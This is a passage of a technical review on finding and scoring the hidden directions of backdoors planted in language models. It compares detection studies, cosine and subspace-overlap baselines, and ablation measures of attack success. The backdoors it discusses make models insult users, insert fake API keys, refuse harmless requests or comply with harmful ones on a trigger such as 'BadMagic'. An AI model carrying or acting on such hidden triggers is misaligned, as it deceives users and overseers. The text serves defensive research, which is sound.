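Qin and colleagues also tried the unsupervised objective, both in its original form and with SAE features. The vectors it found sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and they gave no clue to the trigger. They dropped the method after it failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. This doesn't contradict Mack and Turner's result, which required only that a few vectors in a hundred produce the planted text, not that anyone work out the trigger.

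The supervised methods recovered all three triggers. On the fruit model, the top two features from SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the searcher supplied only the words "I won't answer". SAE-Attribution needed two steps to recover the trigger that combined fruit with snow sports. With ordinary prompts, the top ten features were either about snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared once the prompts were about snow. The sparse method found both concepts in the top three features of its first vector.

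Hua and Qin used the astrology model in their blind auditing game. After some tuning, the sparse method gave Qin a short list of features. One labelled as astrological signs ranked sixth of eight, and another near the top had a label mentioning divine guidance. The list also included features for medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with the language of divination. The search narrowed the possibilities, but Qin still needed to run prompts to identify the trigger.

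Qin and colleagues treat these successes as weak evidence, because a fixed reply may create an unusually simple mechanism inside the model and because the replies hint at their triggers. For example, someone told that a model complains about pseudoscience might guess that the trigger is astrology. The fruit result with the shortened reply suggests that the hint doesn't fully explain the success, at least for that model.

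The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The searcher knew that the model sometimes warns people not to eat bananas and had to discover that peanut allergies trigger the warning. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming syntax. The sparse method trained four vectors that pushed the model to talk about the allergy danger, but none had a peanut feature at the top of its list.

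The other setting used the ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. The searcher tried to recover the concept of Mars from the prompt "Name two moons." and the answer "Phobos and Deimos". SAE-Attribution was run at three layers. At one layer, its top ten features included one related to Mars, along with features for violence, biblical characters and waste. The sparse method's vectors made the model name the two moons, but their top features were unrelated to Mars. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

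The banana result may have occurred because the SAEs came from the original Llama and no longer fitted the fine-tuned model. That cannot explain the failure on Mars, where the model was unchanged. Qin and colleagues also suspect that the fixed target reply contributed, since the banana model might naturally word its warning differently.

Either the search or the interpretation could have caused these failures. A vector trained to produce a reply can do so without pointing along the trigger's direction. But some of the vectors may have pointed towards peanuts without the SAE labels revealing it. Qin and colleagues could have checked by writing prompts about peanut allergies and measuring the cosine between each vector and the resulting contrast. Instead, they judged success by whether someone could recognise the trigger from the features, so a good direction with unhelpful labels would count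 as a failure.

### A general suspicion put into words

Anthropic's search of the sleeper agents required only a suspicion that the model might be hiding something, not knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Its probes were directions computed from "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt lies further along the probe than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. A probe built from only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 99.3% on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Similar questions also scored above 99%, and the approach worked across several base models, ways of planting the backdoor, and behaviours.

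The controls weaken the evidence that the method recovered the true direction. The same method found no separation in the clean base model, as it should. But on the backdoored model, directions built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average. The trigger had apparently changed the activations so much that many different directions could detect the change.

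A probe can therefore have a high AUROC and a low cosine with the true direction. Suppose activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every direction, and the trigger shifts their mean by 40 standard deviations. The two groups' means would still be 4 standard deviations apart along a probe whose cosine with this shift is only 0.1, which gives an AUROC of about 99.8%. Anthropic's researchers reported detection results but not the cosine between their probes and a trigger contrast.

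To find the source of the signal, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, on coding questions with and without the trigger. A little under halfway through the model, the first component separated the triggered coding questions from the rest. Changing the year in non-coding questions, which never set off the insecure code, barely moved the activations along this component. So it seems to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, and not just the digits of the year.

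A later experiment gives some support to the researchers' suspicion that the signal was so strong partly because of how they had planted the backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried the same kind of contrast on a model whose backdoor came from poisoned human feedback during reinforcement learning. The directions they found, for example by contrasting a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but had limited success separating triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Because they didn't use Anthropic's questions, the difference could be due to how the backdoor was planted or to the choice of contrast.

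### A clean model for comparison

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights from before fine-tuning can look for the backdoor in how fine-tuning changed them. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, subtracts the original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and uses singular value decomposition to split the difference ΔW into σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest σ. Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed what the matrix writes into the residual stream. WeightWatch takes the top 20 of these directions from the attention and MLP output matrices at each layer. It records the range of their cosine similarities with activations from ordinary chats, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. On 13 backdoored models, it flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions and at most 1.2% of ordinary inputs.

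Zhong and Raghunathan also report that the ASR fell to 0% in nine of the 13 models. These appear to be the nine in which WeightWatch flagged every triggered completion, so the 0% seems to come from counting flagged answers as blocked, not from ablating a direction.

WeightWatch's directions are candidate directions because the calculation uses no triggered prompts. A 32-layer model yields up to 1,280 of them. In the model with poisoned feedback, a single direction from layer 4 cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts, whether or not the request was harmful. But the backdoor's direction can't be identified from the weights alone. WeightWatch monitors all the directions, so it doesn't need to identify the right one. Zhong and Raghunathan report detection rates but don't compare any of the directions with a trigger contrast.

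In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model, which need not be the suspect's direct ancestor, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns to imitate everything else, and the remaining gap between the two models should be largest on prompts close to the trigger. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and scored the ranking with nDCG, which equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31.

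One of these backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts had a gap about six standard deviations above the benign average, so an auditor could find the topic without finding the trigger. This depends on the trigger having related topics. An arbitrary string has none, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect a generic set of prompts to lead to it. They also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which makes the ranking easier than with a random sample of chats.

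The search outputs a ranked list of prompts, but the gap between the two models' activations at each layer is a vector. A searcher could average this vector over the top-ranked groups to get a candidate direction. Haselhorst and colleagues use only the gap's size, or the angle between the activations, so the quality of such a candidate is unknown.

### Direct comparisons with the trigger's direction

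None of the five searches above reports a cosine with a direction computed from the trigger. Some studies that do work with such directions sound trigger-free but need triggered inputs. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) estimates a backdoor direction in image classifiers when the trigger is unknown, but it starts from a set of images that contain the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds relevant SAE features by comparing a clean model with a backdoored one on triggered prompts.

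The closest thing to a direct score comes from a study about removing backdoors, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that the defender knows the hidden behaviour but not the trigger. The defender plants a second "dummy" backdoor, with the same behaviour but their own trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also disables the attacker's backdoor.

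Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions of different backdoors, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings such as "BadMagic", writing styles such as Shakespeare's, and sentence structures. For each trigger, they averaged the difference between triggered and untriggered activations at the last token over 50 examples. They then computed the cosine between the averages for two triggers at each layer. In the middle and later layers, the cosines were 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

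If one trigger is the attacker's and the other is the defender's, the defender's average is a candidate direction computed without the attacker's trigger, and the cosine measures how closely it matches the attacker's direction. Iwahana and colleagues don't present this as a way to recover directions, and the 0.8, though high, may overstate how well it would work in an audit. They planted both backdoors in the same training run, whereas an auditor would have to add the dummy backdoor to a finished model. They also note that backdoors with the same purpose produce similar outputs, which may account for part of the similarity.

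Much of the shared direction could be the ordinary switch between refusing and complying. On Qwen, Kim and colleagues computed a direction for the backdoor that refuses harmless requests, and it had an overlap of 0.73 with their four-dimensional space of ordinary refusal directions. The direction for a backdoor that switches refusal off may overlap similarly. If so, a searcher could score well by submitting the ordinary refusal direction with its sign reversed, without training a dummy backdoor. The cosines of 0.8 would be more informative alongside that simpler candidate's score.

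The removal results suggest that the backdoors share more than a general tendency to comply. When Iwahana and colleagues added the dummy to an already backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then trained it away, the ASR for an unknown string trigger fell from 84% to 1%. Training the same model on ordinary refusals lowered it only to 58%. For a Shakespearean trigger, removing the dummy cut the ASR from 93% to 7%, while training on refusals lowered it only to 88%. But the method changes the weights by fine-tuning, so these results can't show that the shared direction carried the backdoor.

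String triggers may be similar partly because the attacker's backdoor responds to more than its own trigger. Iwahana and colleagues used "BadMagic" as the dummy's trigger. Before they added the dummy to the Llama model with the string trigger, "BadMagic" already produced the harmful behaviour on 33% of prompts, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger. On Mistral, the figures were 12% and 4%. On a Mistral model with a backdoor that inserts the insult "You are stupid", "BadMagic" had no effect before the dummy was planted, but removing a dummy version of the insult still lowered the attacker's ASR from 100% to 1.5%.

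This method works much less well when the defender guesses the wrong behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy backdoor for insults did not reliably remove one for harmful requests. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors with different behaviours in each of six models, then removed them one at a time. Removing one sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any of the backdoors that switch the text to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one that switches to French, but removing one that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" left it almost intact.

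Bouger and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing how much each removal changes the activations of each model component. Removals with similar profiles of change tend to affect each other's backdoors. But a profile contains only the size of each change, so two removals that move the activations equally far in perpendicular directions would have the same profile. The measure therefore can't be used to score a candidate direction.

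## Cosine similarity and subspace overlap

A score for a candidate has to depend on where the candidate points. The simplest such score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate u and the reference r:

cos(u, r) = (u·r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For unit vectors, it equals the dot product.

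Both vectors must come from the same layer and token positions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that having the same number of entries does not make two vectors read at different places in a model comparable. A keyholder who receives a candidate for layer 19 should therefore compute a reference at layer 19, not reuse the one from layer 20.

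In some parts of a model, the cosine between two vectors has no fixed meaning. Inside an attention head, multiplying the query weights by a suitable invertible matrix changes the angles between query vectors, but if the key weights are adjusted to compensate, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that an angle measured there is a property of how the weights are written, not of the model. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply to cosines between residual-stream directions.

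The sign of the cosine matters for activation addition but not for ablation. Ablation subtracts u(u·h), which is the same for u and −u because both factors change sign. A searcher who submits −r gets a cosine of −1, yet ablating −r has the same effect as ablating r. Adding −r, however, pushes the activations away from their triggered state. The keyholder should therefore use the absolute value when testing whether a direction removes the backdoor behavior, and the signed value when testing whether it induces it. Some searches don't determine the sign. The singular value decomposition in WeightWatch, for example, can return either u or −u, so the keyholder has to try both.

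### What chance produces

Suppose r is fixed and u is a random unit vector in d dimensions. If r lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.02. Fewer than one random vector in a million would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

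A search that submits many candidates gets many chances. Among N random unit vectors, the largest absolute cosine with r is on average no more than about

√(2 ln(2N) / d).

With d = 2,560, the largest cosine expected by chance is 0.064 for the hundred vectors that Mack and Turner trained per model, and 0.078 for the 1,280 that WeightWatch can extract from a 32-layer model. Even a million random candidates would raise it to just 0.11, so a large random search doesn't explain a cosine of 0.3. Such a cosine can still be very weak evidence that the candidate is the true direction, because random vectors are a weak baseline.

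### Harder baselines

The 1/√d rule assumes that every direction is equally likely. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and a candidate computed from activations will tend to lean towards the same few directions as the reference. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the axes, two independent random vectors with that spread have a typical cosine of about

√(Σλ²) / Σλ.

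Suppose 10 of the 2,560 axes have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The numerator is √102,550 ≈ 320 and the denominator is 3,550, so the typical cosine is 0.09. That is more than four times the chance level for evenly spread vectors in 2,560 dimensions, and matches the chance level for evenly spread vectors in about 120 dimensions.

Real directions can be much closer than that. In the speech model of *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, happiness had a cosine of 0.60 with itself across separate groups of speakers, but 0.59 with surprise. The margin, an emotion's cosine with itself minus its cosine with the nearest other emotion, separated the emotions that steered the voice to their own target from those that didn't. It was 0.58 for sadness and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the high-arousal emotions. This result covers only one speech model and a handful of emotions, but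 the same subtraction works for a backdoor. The keyholder subtracts the best baseline direction's cosine from the candidate's, and at least three baselines are worth computing.

One baseline comes from running the same triggered and untriggered prompts through the clean model, from before the backdoor was added. The keyholder subtracts the means as usual, and any shift comes from the trigger's text. If that shift has a cosine of 0.4 with the reference, a candidate that also scores 0.4 may reflect only the presence of the word "BadMagic". The backdoored model must have been trained directly from the clean one, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates.

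Contrasts between unrelated sets of prompts, such as cooking against law or long questions against short ones, account directly for the uneven spread of activations. A few hundred of these contrasts give a distribution of cosines with the reference direction, and a candidate's cosine should be higher than nearly all of them.

The mean activation is a baseline because raw activations share a large common part that has nothing to do with the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of harmful prompts with and without a trigger. The two sets looked highly similar in the first layer, which they attributed to the prompts' similar text and format. Subtracting one mean from another cancels the common part only if it is equally large in both. In the earlier two-number example, the untriggered mean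 (−1, 2) has a cosine of 0.45 with the plain difference v = (0.6, 0.8), so a searcher could score 0.45 by averaging ordinary activations. The same mean has a cosine of 0 with b, because Kim and colleagues' extra step makes b perpendicular to it.

### Other ways of measuring the angle

A cosine depends on the units of the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Yao and colleagues note that a difference in means doesn't require any notion of angle, so a keyholder who scores by cosine adds an assumption that wasn't needed to compute the reference.

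Using the ordinary angle is partly justified in the residual stream. Gemma and Qwen rescale each layer's input according to its ordinary length, so tripling one coordinate would change the model's behaviour, not just how we describe the model. But a shift of one unit can still matter more in some directions than in others.

#### Whitening

Whitening measures each shift against the natural variation of the activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of activations on ordinary prompts. The keyholder multiplies both vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and then takes the cosine, which gives

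uᵀΣ⁻¹r / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(rᵀΣ⁻¹r)).

Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, leaving (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine falls to 0. The ordinary cosine was high only because both vectors have a large component along a direction where activations vary a lot. Rescaling the coordinates also doesn't change the whitened cosine, because the covariance rescales with them.

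Whitening is based on the assumption that a shift matters in proportion to how unusual it is. This is reasonable for detection, but later layers might ignore a very unusual shift. Estimating a full covariance in 2,560 dimensions also takes well over 2,560 independent activations, and dividing by the small variances magnifies any noise the two vectors have in those directions. A keyholder with 100 prompts would have to add a constant to the small variances before dividing, and the score would then depend on that constant.

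#### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base their geometry on the model's vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of its final activation with the token's unembedding vector γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the token vectors by an invertible matrix A and the activations by the inverse transpose of A leaves every output probability unchanged. The outputs therefore don't determine the angles at this point in the model, so the angles have to be fixed some other way.

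Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change without the other, as a word's language can change without its number. In practice, according to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), using this inner product amounts to whitening the token vectors by multiplying them by Σ_γ^(−1/2), where Σ_γ is their covariance over the vocabulary.

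Candidate and reference directions live among the activations, so they need the opposite factor, Σ_γ^(1/2). Their causal cosine is then

uᵀΣ_γ r / √((uᵀΣ_γ u)(rᵀΣ_γ r)).

Adding u to the final activation changes the score of each token y by u·γ(y), and adding r changes it by r·γ(y). The causal cosine is the correlation between these two lists of changes across the vocabulary, so it is high if both directions raise the scores of "stupid" and "idiot" and lower the scores of the same polite words.

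For backdoors, the main weakness is that the definition applies to the final activations, while keyholders usually want a reference from the middle of the model. Applied at layer 17 of 34, it measures only what the direction would do to the output if the remaining layers passed it through unchanged. It also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including thousands that the model would never produce in a given context.

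*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular arrangements found in this line of work occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. If so, a causal cosine near 0 is weak evidence that two directions represent different things. The ordinary cosine is the better default, with the whitened version as a check. The baselines and the noise ceiling must use the same inner product as the score.

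### Overlap with a subspace

When a backdoor or a rival explanation takes up several directions, the keyholder needs the angle between a vector and a subspace. Let e₁, …, e_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The overlap of a unit vector r with it is the length of r's projection:

overlap = √((e₁·r)² + … + (e_k·r)²).

The overlap is also the highest absolute cosine that r has with any direction in the subspace. A candidate that lies inside a four-dimensional reference space and has a cosine of 0.5 with each axis has an overlap of √(4 × 0.25) = 1, as it should.

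Each extra dimension adds a squared cosine to the sum, so the overlap can't fall as k grows. For a random subspace, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so the overlap expected by chance is about √(k/d). In 2,560 dimensions, this is 0.04 for four directions, 0.20 for a hundred and 0.50 for 640. If a search returns a hundred candidates and the keyholder scores the subspace they span, an overlap of 0.2 is no better than chance. Anyone who reports an overlap should also report k and the overlap for other k-dimensional subspaces, ideally ones made from unrelated contrasts.

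### A high score for the wrong direction

Kim and colleagues used this measure to check how much their backdoor directions overlap with ordinary refusal. They computed the overlap with the main refusal direction alone (k = 1) and with all four refusal directions (k = 4), then averaged over layers 12 to 34. The trigger was "BadMagic".

| Planted behaviour | Gemma, k = 1 | Gemma, k = 4 | Qwen, k = 1 | Qwen, k = 4 |
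|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake API key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Random vector | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last row is the chance level from the formulas above. Using ten refusal directions instead of four raised the overlaps by only another 0.03 to 0.11.

A searcher looking for the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests could submit the main refusal direction, which anyone can compute from a clean model with the method of Arditi and colleagues. This direction would score 0.51 on Gemma and 0.66 on Qwen, 25 to 33 times the chance level, even though the searcher would have learned nothing about the backdoor.

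The insult backdoor's overlap with refusal is more surprising, since an insult isn't a refusal. On Gemma, its overlap is only 0.11 with the main refusal direction but 0.40 with all four refusal directions, which is ten times chance. A keyholder who checked only the main direction would conclude that the two behaviours were almost unrelated.

One remedy is to remove the refusal part f from both vectors before comparing them. For unit vectors, the cosine of what remains is

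(u·r − (u·f)(r·f)) / √((1 − (u·f)²)(1 − (r·f)²)).

On Qwen, r·f = 0.66, so a candidate that is plain refusal has a cosine of 0.66 with the reference. A candidate perpendicular to refusal can have the same cosine. Subtracting refusal leaves nothing of the first candidate, but raises the second's score to 0.66/√(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.88. However, as with the French direction in the Gaperon models, the subtraction may discard part of the backdoor's own mechanism, so the keyholder should report the cosine both with and without it. Removing all four refusal directions would leave about half the length of Qwen's reference, and sampling noise would make up a larger share of what was left.

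Kim and colleagues give two values for the same overlap in Qwen, 0.86 here and the 0.73 quoted earlier, and don't explain the difference. Most likely, the 0.73 is the square of the overlap. An overlap of 0.856 rounds to 0.86, and its square is 0.73, which would be the share of the direction's squared length that lies in the refusal subspace. The match isn't proof, particularly because the 0.86 is an average over layers.

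The two numbers might instead belong to different versions of the direction, 0.73 to the plain contrast and 0.86 to the one that uses a shared answer. But Kim and colleagues cite the 0.73 as their reason for giving up the plain contrast, and on this reading the change would have made the overlap worse. Both values are far above chance, so the warning about refusal applies either way.

### What a cosine implies for ablation

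Suppose the trigger shifts an activation by s units along the reference direction r, and the keyholder ablates a candidate u whose cosine with r is c. The component of the shift along u has length sc, so the ablation leaves

s·r − sc·u.

Taking the dot product with r gives the part that still lies along the reference:

s − sc² = s(1 − c²).

The ablation removes a fraction c² of the shift along the reference direction r. It also adds a component perpendicular to r, because u doesn't point exactly along r. The remaining shift, including this component, has length s√(1 − c²).

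| Cosine c | Removed along the reference | Length of the remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.97 | 94% | 24% |

Ablating a direction whose cosine with the true backdoor direction is 0.5 removes only a quarter of the shift, even though 0.5 is 25 times the chance level in these models. The same formula holds for a subspace, with the overlap in place of c. Ablating the main refusal direction on Qwen would therefore remove about 44% of the refusing backdoor's shift, and ablating all four refusal directions would remove about 74%.

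The two-number example gives the same result. The trigger's shift there was (3, 4), which is 5 units along v. Ablating b, whose cosine with v is 0.89, subtracts (4, 2) from the shift and leaves (−1, 2). The dot product of (−1, 2) with v is 1, or 20% of the original 5.

The attack success rate need not fall by the same fraction c². The model's choice of words depends on the shift through many nonlinear steps, so a small remaining shift may have as much effect as the full one. Kim and colleagues found that at layer 30 of Gemma, the trigger for the insult moves activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. Removing a candidate direction with a cosine of 0.9 would leave more than 7 of them. If 3 were enough to produce "You are stupid!", only a candidate with a cosine above 0.96 would stop the insult. If the insult needed 35, a cosine of 0.4 would be enough to stop it.

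Ablating a direction that has a low cosine with the reference can also remove the backdoor completely. The reference may contain material that has no effect on later layers, such as a trace of the trigger's wording. If the part that causes the behaviour has a cosine of only 0.5 with the reference and the rest is inert, a search that found exactly the causal part would score 0.5, and ablating that part would remove the backdoor.

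*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general argument that vectors with different directions can have the same effect. When v is small, adding it to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, although their cosine can be anything below 1, depending on the length of v₀. In practice, v₀ only needs to have a negligible effect.

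Their experiments support this less strongly than the argument does. For five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, they computed one vector as a difference in means and another as the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet texts steered with one vector differed from texts steered with the other by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. The lowest cosine was for sentiment on Llama. There the two vectors point in partly opposite directions, so if either had a strong effect, the other should have pushed sentiment the opposite way. Near-equal scores are what we would expect if neither vector had much effect, so the result doesn't show that two very different directions can both steer strongly.

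The argument is also about adding a candidate, and it applies only partly to ablating one. An inert component v₀ has no effect when the keyholder adds the candidate, but it affects how much is removed when the keyholder ablates it, because that amount depends on the dot product of the whole candidate with the activation. Two candidates that have identical effects when added can therefore remove different amounts of the trigger's shift when ablated.

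## Share of attack success removed by ablation

A candidate's cosine with the reference predicts how much of the trigger's shift an ablation removes, but not how often the model still insults people. The keyholder can count that directly by ablating the candidate and rerunning the triggered prompts. The measure is

share removed = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − ATR before).

The denominator, the attack success rate (ASR) minus the accidental trigger rate (ATR), is the part of the ASR that depends on the trigger. A share of 0 means the ablation had no effect on the backdoor. A share of 1 means triggered prompts now produce the behaviour only as often as untriggered prompts did before the ablation.

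Even the reference direction may not reach 1, as with the refusing backdoor on Qwen. Nobody should expect a searcher without the trigger to do better, so the keyholder ablates the reference in exactly the same way and divides:

normalised share = candidate's share / reference's share.

A value of 1 means that ablating the candidate direction removes the backdoor as well as ablating a direction found using the trigger. The approach goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who compared how often models refused harmful requests before and after ablating the refusal direction.

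### A worked example

Kim and colleagues provide real numbers in their comparison of token positions. On Qwen, the insult triggered by "BadMagic" had an ASR of 100% and an ATR of 4.5%. Removing the direction averaged over all generated tokens left an ASR of 2.5%, so that direction can serve as the reference. Removing the direction read at the first generated token left 26.5%. Kim and colleagues used the trigger to compute both, but suppose a searcher had found the first-token direction without it. Then

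candidate's share = (100 − 26.5) / (100 − 4.5) = 0.77,
reference's share = (100 − 2.5) / (100 − 4.5) = 1.02,
normalised share = 0.77 / 1.02 = 0.75.

The reference's share is slightly above 1 because removing the direction also lowered the rate on untriggered prompts, from 4.5% to 2.5%.

The ATR cancels in the division, so the normalised share is the fall in ASR from ablating the candidate divided by the fall from ablating the reference, 73.5/97.5. The plain shares are still worth stating because they show whether ablating the reference has much effect. If ablating the reference lowers the ASR by only 10 points and ablating the candidate lowers it by 9, the normalised share is 0.9, although both effects are small.

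Subtracting the new ATR from the new ASR can count damage to the model as a reduction in attack success. On Gemma, removing the direction read at the last prompt token left the ASR at 100% and raised the ATR from 2.5% to 7%. The gap between the two rates shrank by about 5% only because more untriggered prompts scored as insults.

With 200 prompts, an ASR of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200). This is 3.1 percentage points at 26.5% and 1.1 points at 2.5%. The normalised share of 0.75 therefore has a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.82. At an ASR of 100% the formula gives an error of zero, which is too low, because 200 hits out of 200 are compatible with a true rate as low as 98.5%.

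Two candidates that leave ASRs of 26.5% and 20% are hard to tell apart when tested on separate sets of prompts, because the standard error of the 6.5-point difference is 4.2 points. The keyholder can reduce this error by running both candidates on the same prompts and comparing only the prompts where they disagree. If one candidate alone stopped the insult on 17 prompts and the other alone on 4, the difference would still be 6.5 points, but its standard error would fall to 2.2 points.

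### Choices that change the result

#### Layers

Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer, mostly for simplicity. In an online comment about the work, Arditi says that the ablation matters only in a narrow band of layers. Ablating more layers than necessary can harm a model's capabilities. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of Gemma instead of layers 12 to 34, the ASR for the insult fell from 3% to 0%, but the average loss on capability benchmarks rose from 0.2% to 4%. Untriggered prompts also scored 3% after the narrower edit, so there was no backdoor left for the wider edit to remove.

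A searcher usually submits a direction from a single layer. Ablating it only at that layer is the most specific test, but later layers can write the same information back. Ablating it at every layer prevents this, but assumes that the direction means the same thing throughout the model. Either choice is defensible if the keyholder ablates the reference direction the same way.

A weak reference makes the normalised share noisier, though. Suppose ablating the reference at one layer lowers the ASR from 100% to 60%, and ablating the candidate lowers it to 70%. The normalised share is again 0.75, but its standard error is now about 0.10.

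#### Token positions

The model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so ablating only at the generated tokens is too late to stop it from writing "You", after which it may well continue with "are stupid!". If the ablation covers only the prompt, the answer tokens can still get information about the trigger through attention in the layers below the ablated one. Kim and colleagues ablated at the last prompt token and at every generated token in their tests on refusal.

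#### Run time or weights

Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating at run time only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34, so anything the first 11 layers wrote along the direction stays in the residual stream. Run-time ablation at layer 12 would remove it.

In Gemma, a direction removed from an MLP's output matrix may still reach the residual stream, because the model normalises the MLP output before adding it to the stream, and this step scales each coordinate by a learned factor. For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, an edited matrix might output (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. If the scaling then doubles the first coordinate, the result is (1.6, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0.48.

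Run-time ablation avoids both problems and is easier to repeat for hundreds of candidates, but weight editing is closer to what an auditor would do to repair a model.

#### Zero or the clean mean

Standard ablation sets the component along v to zero, but ordinary prompts may have a component along v too. The alternative is to set it to its average on untriggered prompts, whose mean activation is μᵒ:

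h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·μᵒ).

In the two-number example, the triggered activation is (2, 6) and the untriggered one is (−1, 2), so v·μᵒ = 1. Ablating to zero sends the triggered activation to (−1.6, 1.2). Ablating to the clean mean adds back (0.6, 0.8) and gives (−1, 2), which is the untriggered activation.

Ablating to zero and ablating to the clean mean are identical for the direction b that Kim and colleagues compute, because they made b perpendicular to μᵒ. A searcher's candidate usually won't be perpendicular to μᵒ, so ablating it to zero would disturb every prompt, while ablating b would not. A keyholder who wants a fair comparison should ablate both to the clean mean.

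The choice may also depend on what the direction represents. Arditi tentatively suggests that some features, such as refusal, are either on or off, so removing them makes sense, while others, such as sentiment, vary continuously from negative to positive. Setting a continuous feature to zero may not give it the value it would have had without the trigger.

### Random controls

Any large enough disturbance changes what a model does, so a fall in ASR doesn't by itself show that the candidate is related to the backdoor. The keyholder also needs to know how far ASR would fall after an equally large disturbance in an arbitrary direction.

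Ablating a random direction is too gentle a control. In 2,560 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 2% of the activation's length, so the ablation removes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues instead measured how much the real ablation took away from each activation, and took away the same amount along a random direction u. For a single direction v, this amounts to

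h′ = h − (v·h)u.

They applied this control to refusal, using 128 harmful requests that each backdoored model had previously refused. The ablation covered one middle layer (layer 17 in Gemma and layer 18 in Qwen). A classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the refusal rate after each ablation, with the range over three random controls.

| Directions ablated | Gemma | Gemma, random controls | Qwen | Qwen, random controls |
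|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Main refusal direction | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
| Three further directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
| All four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

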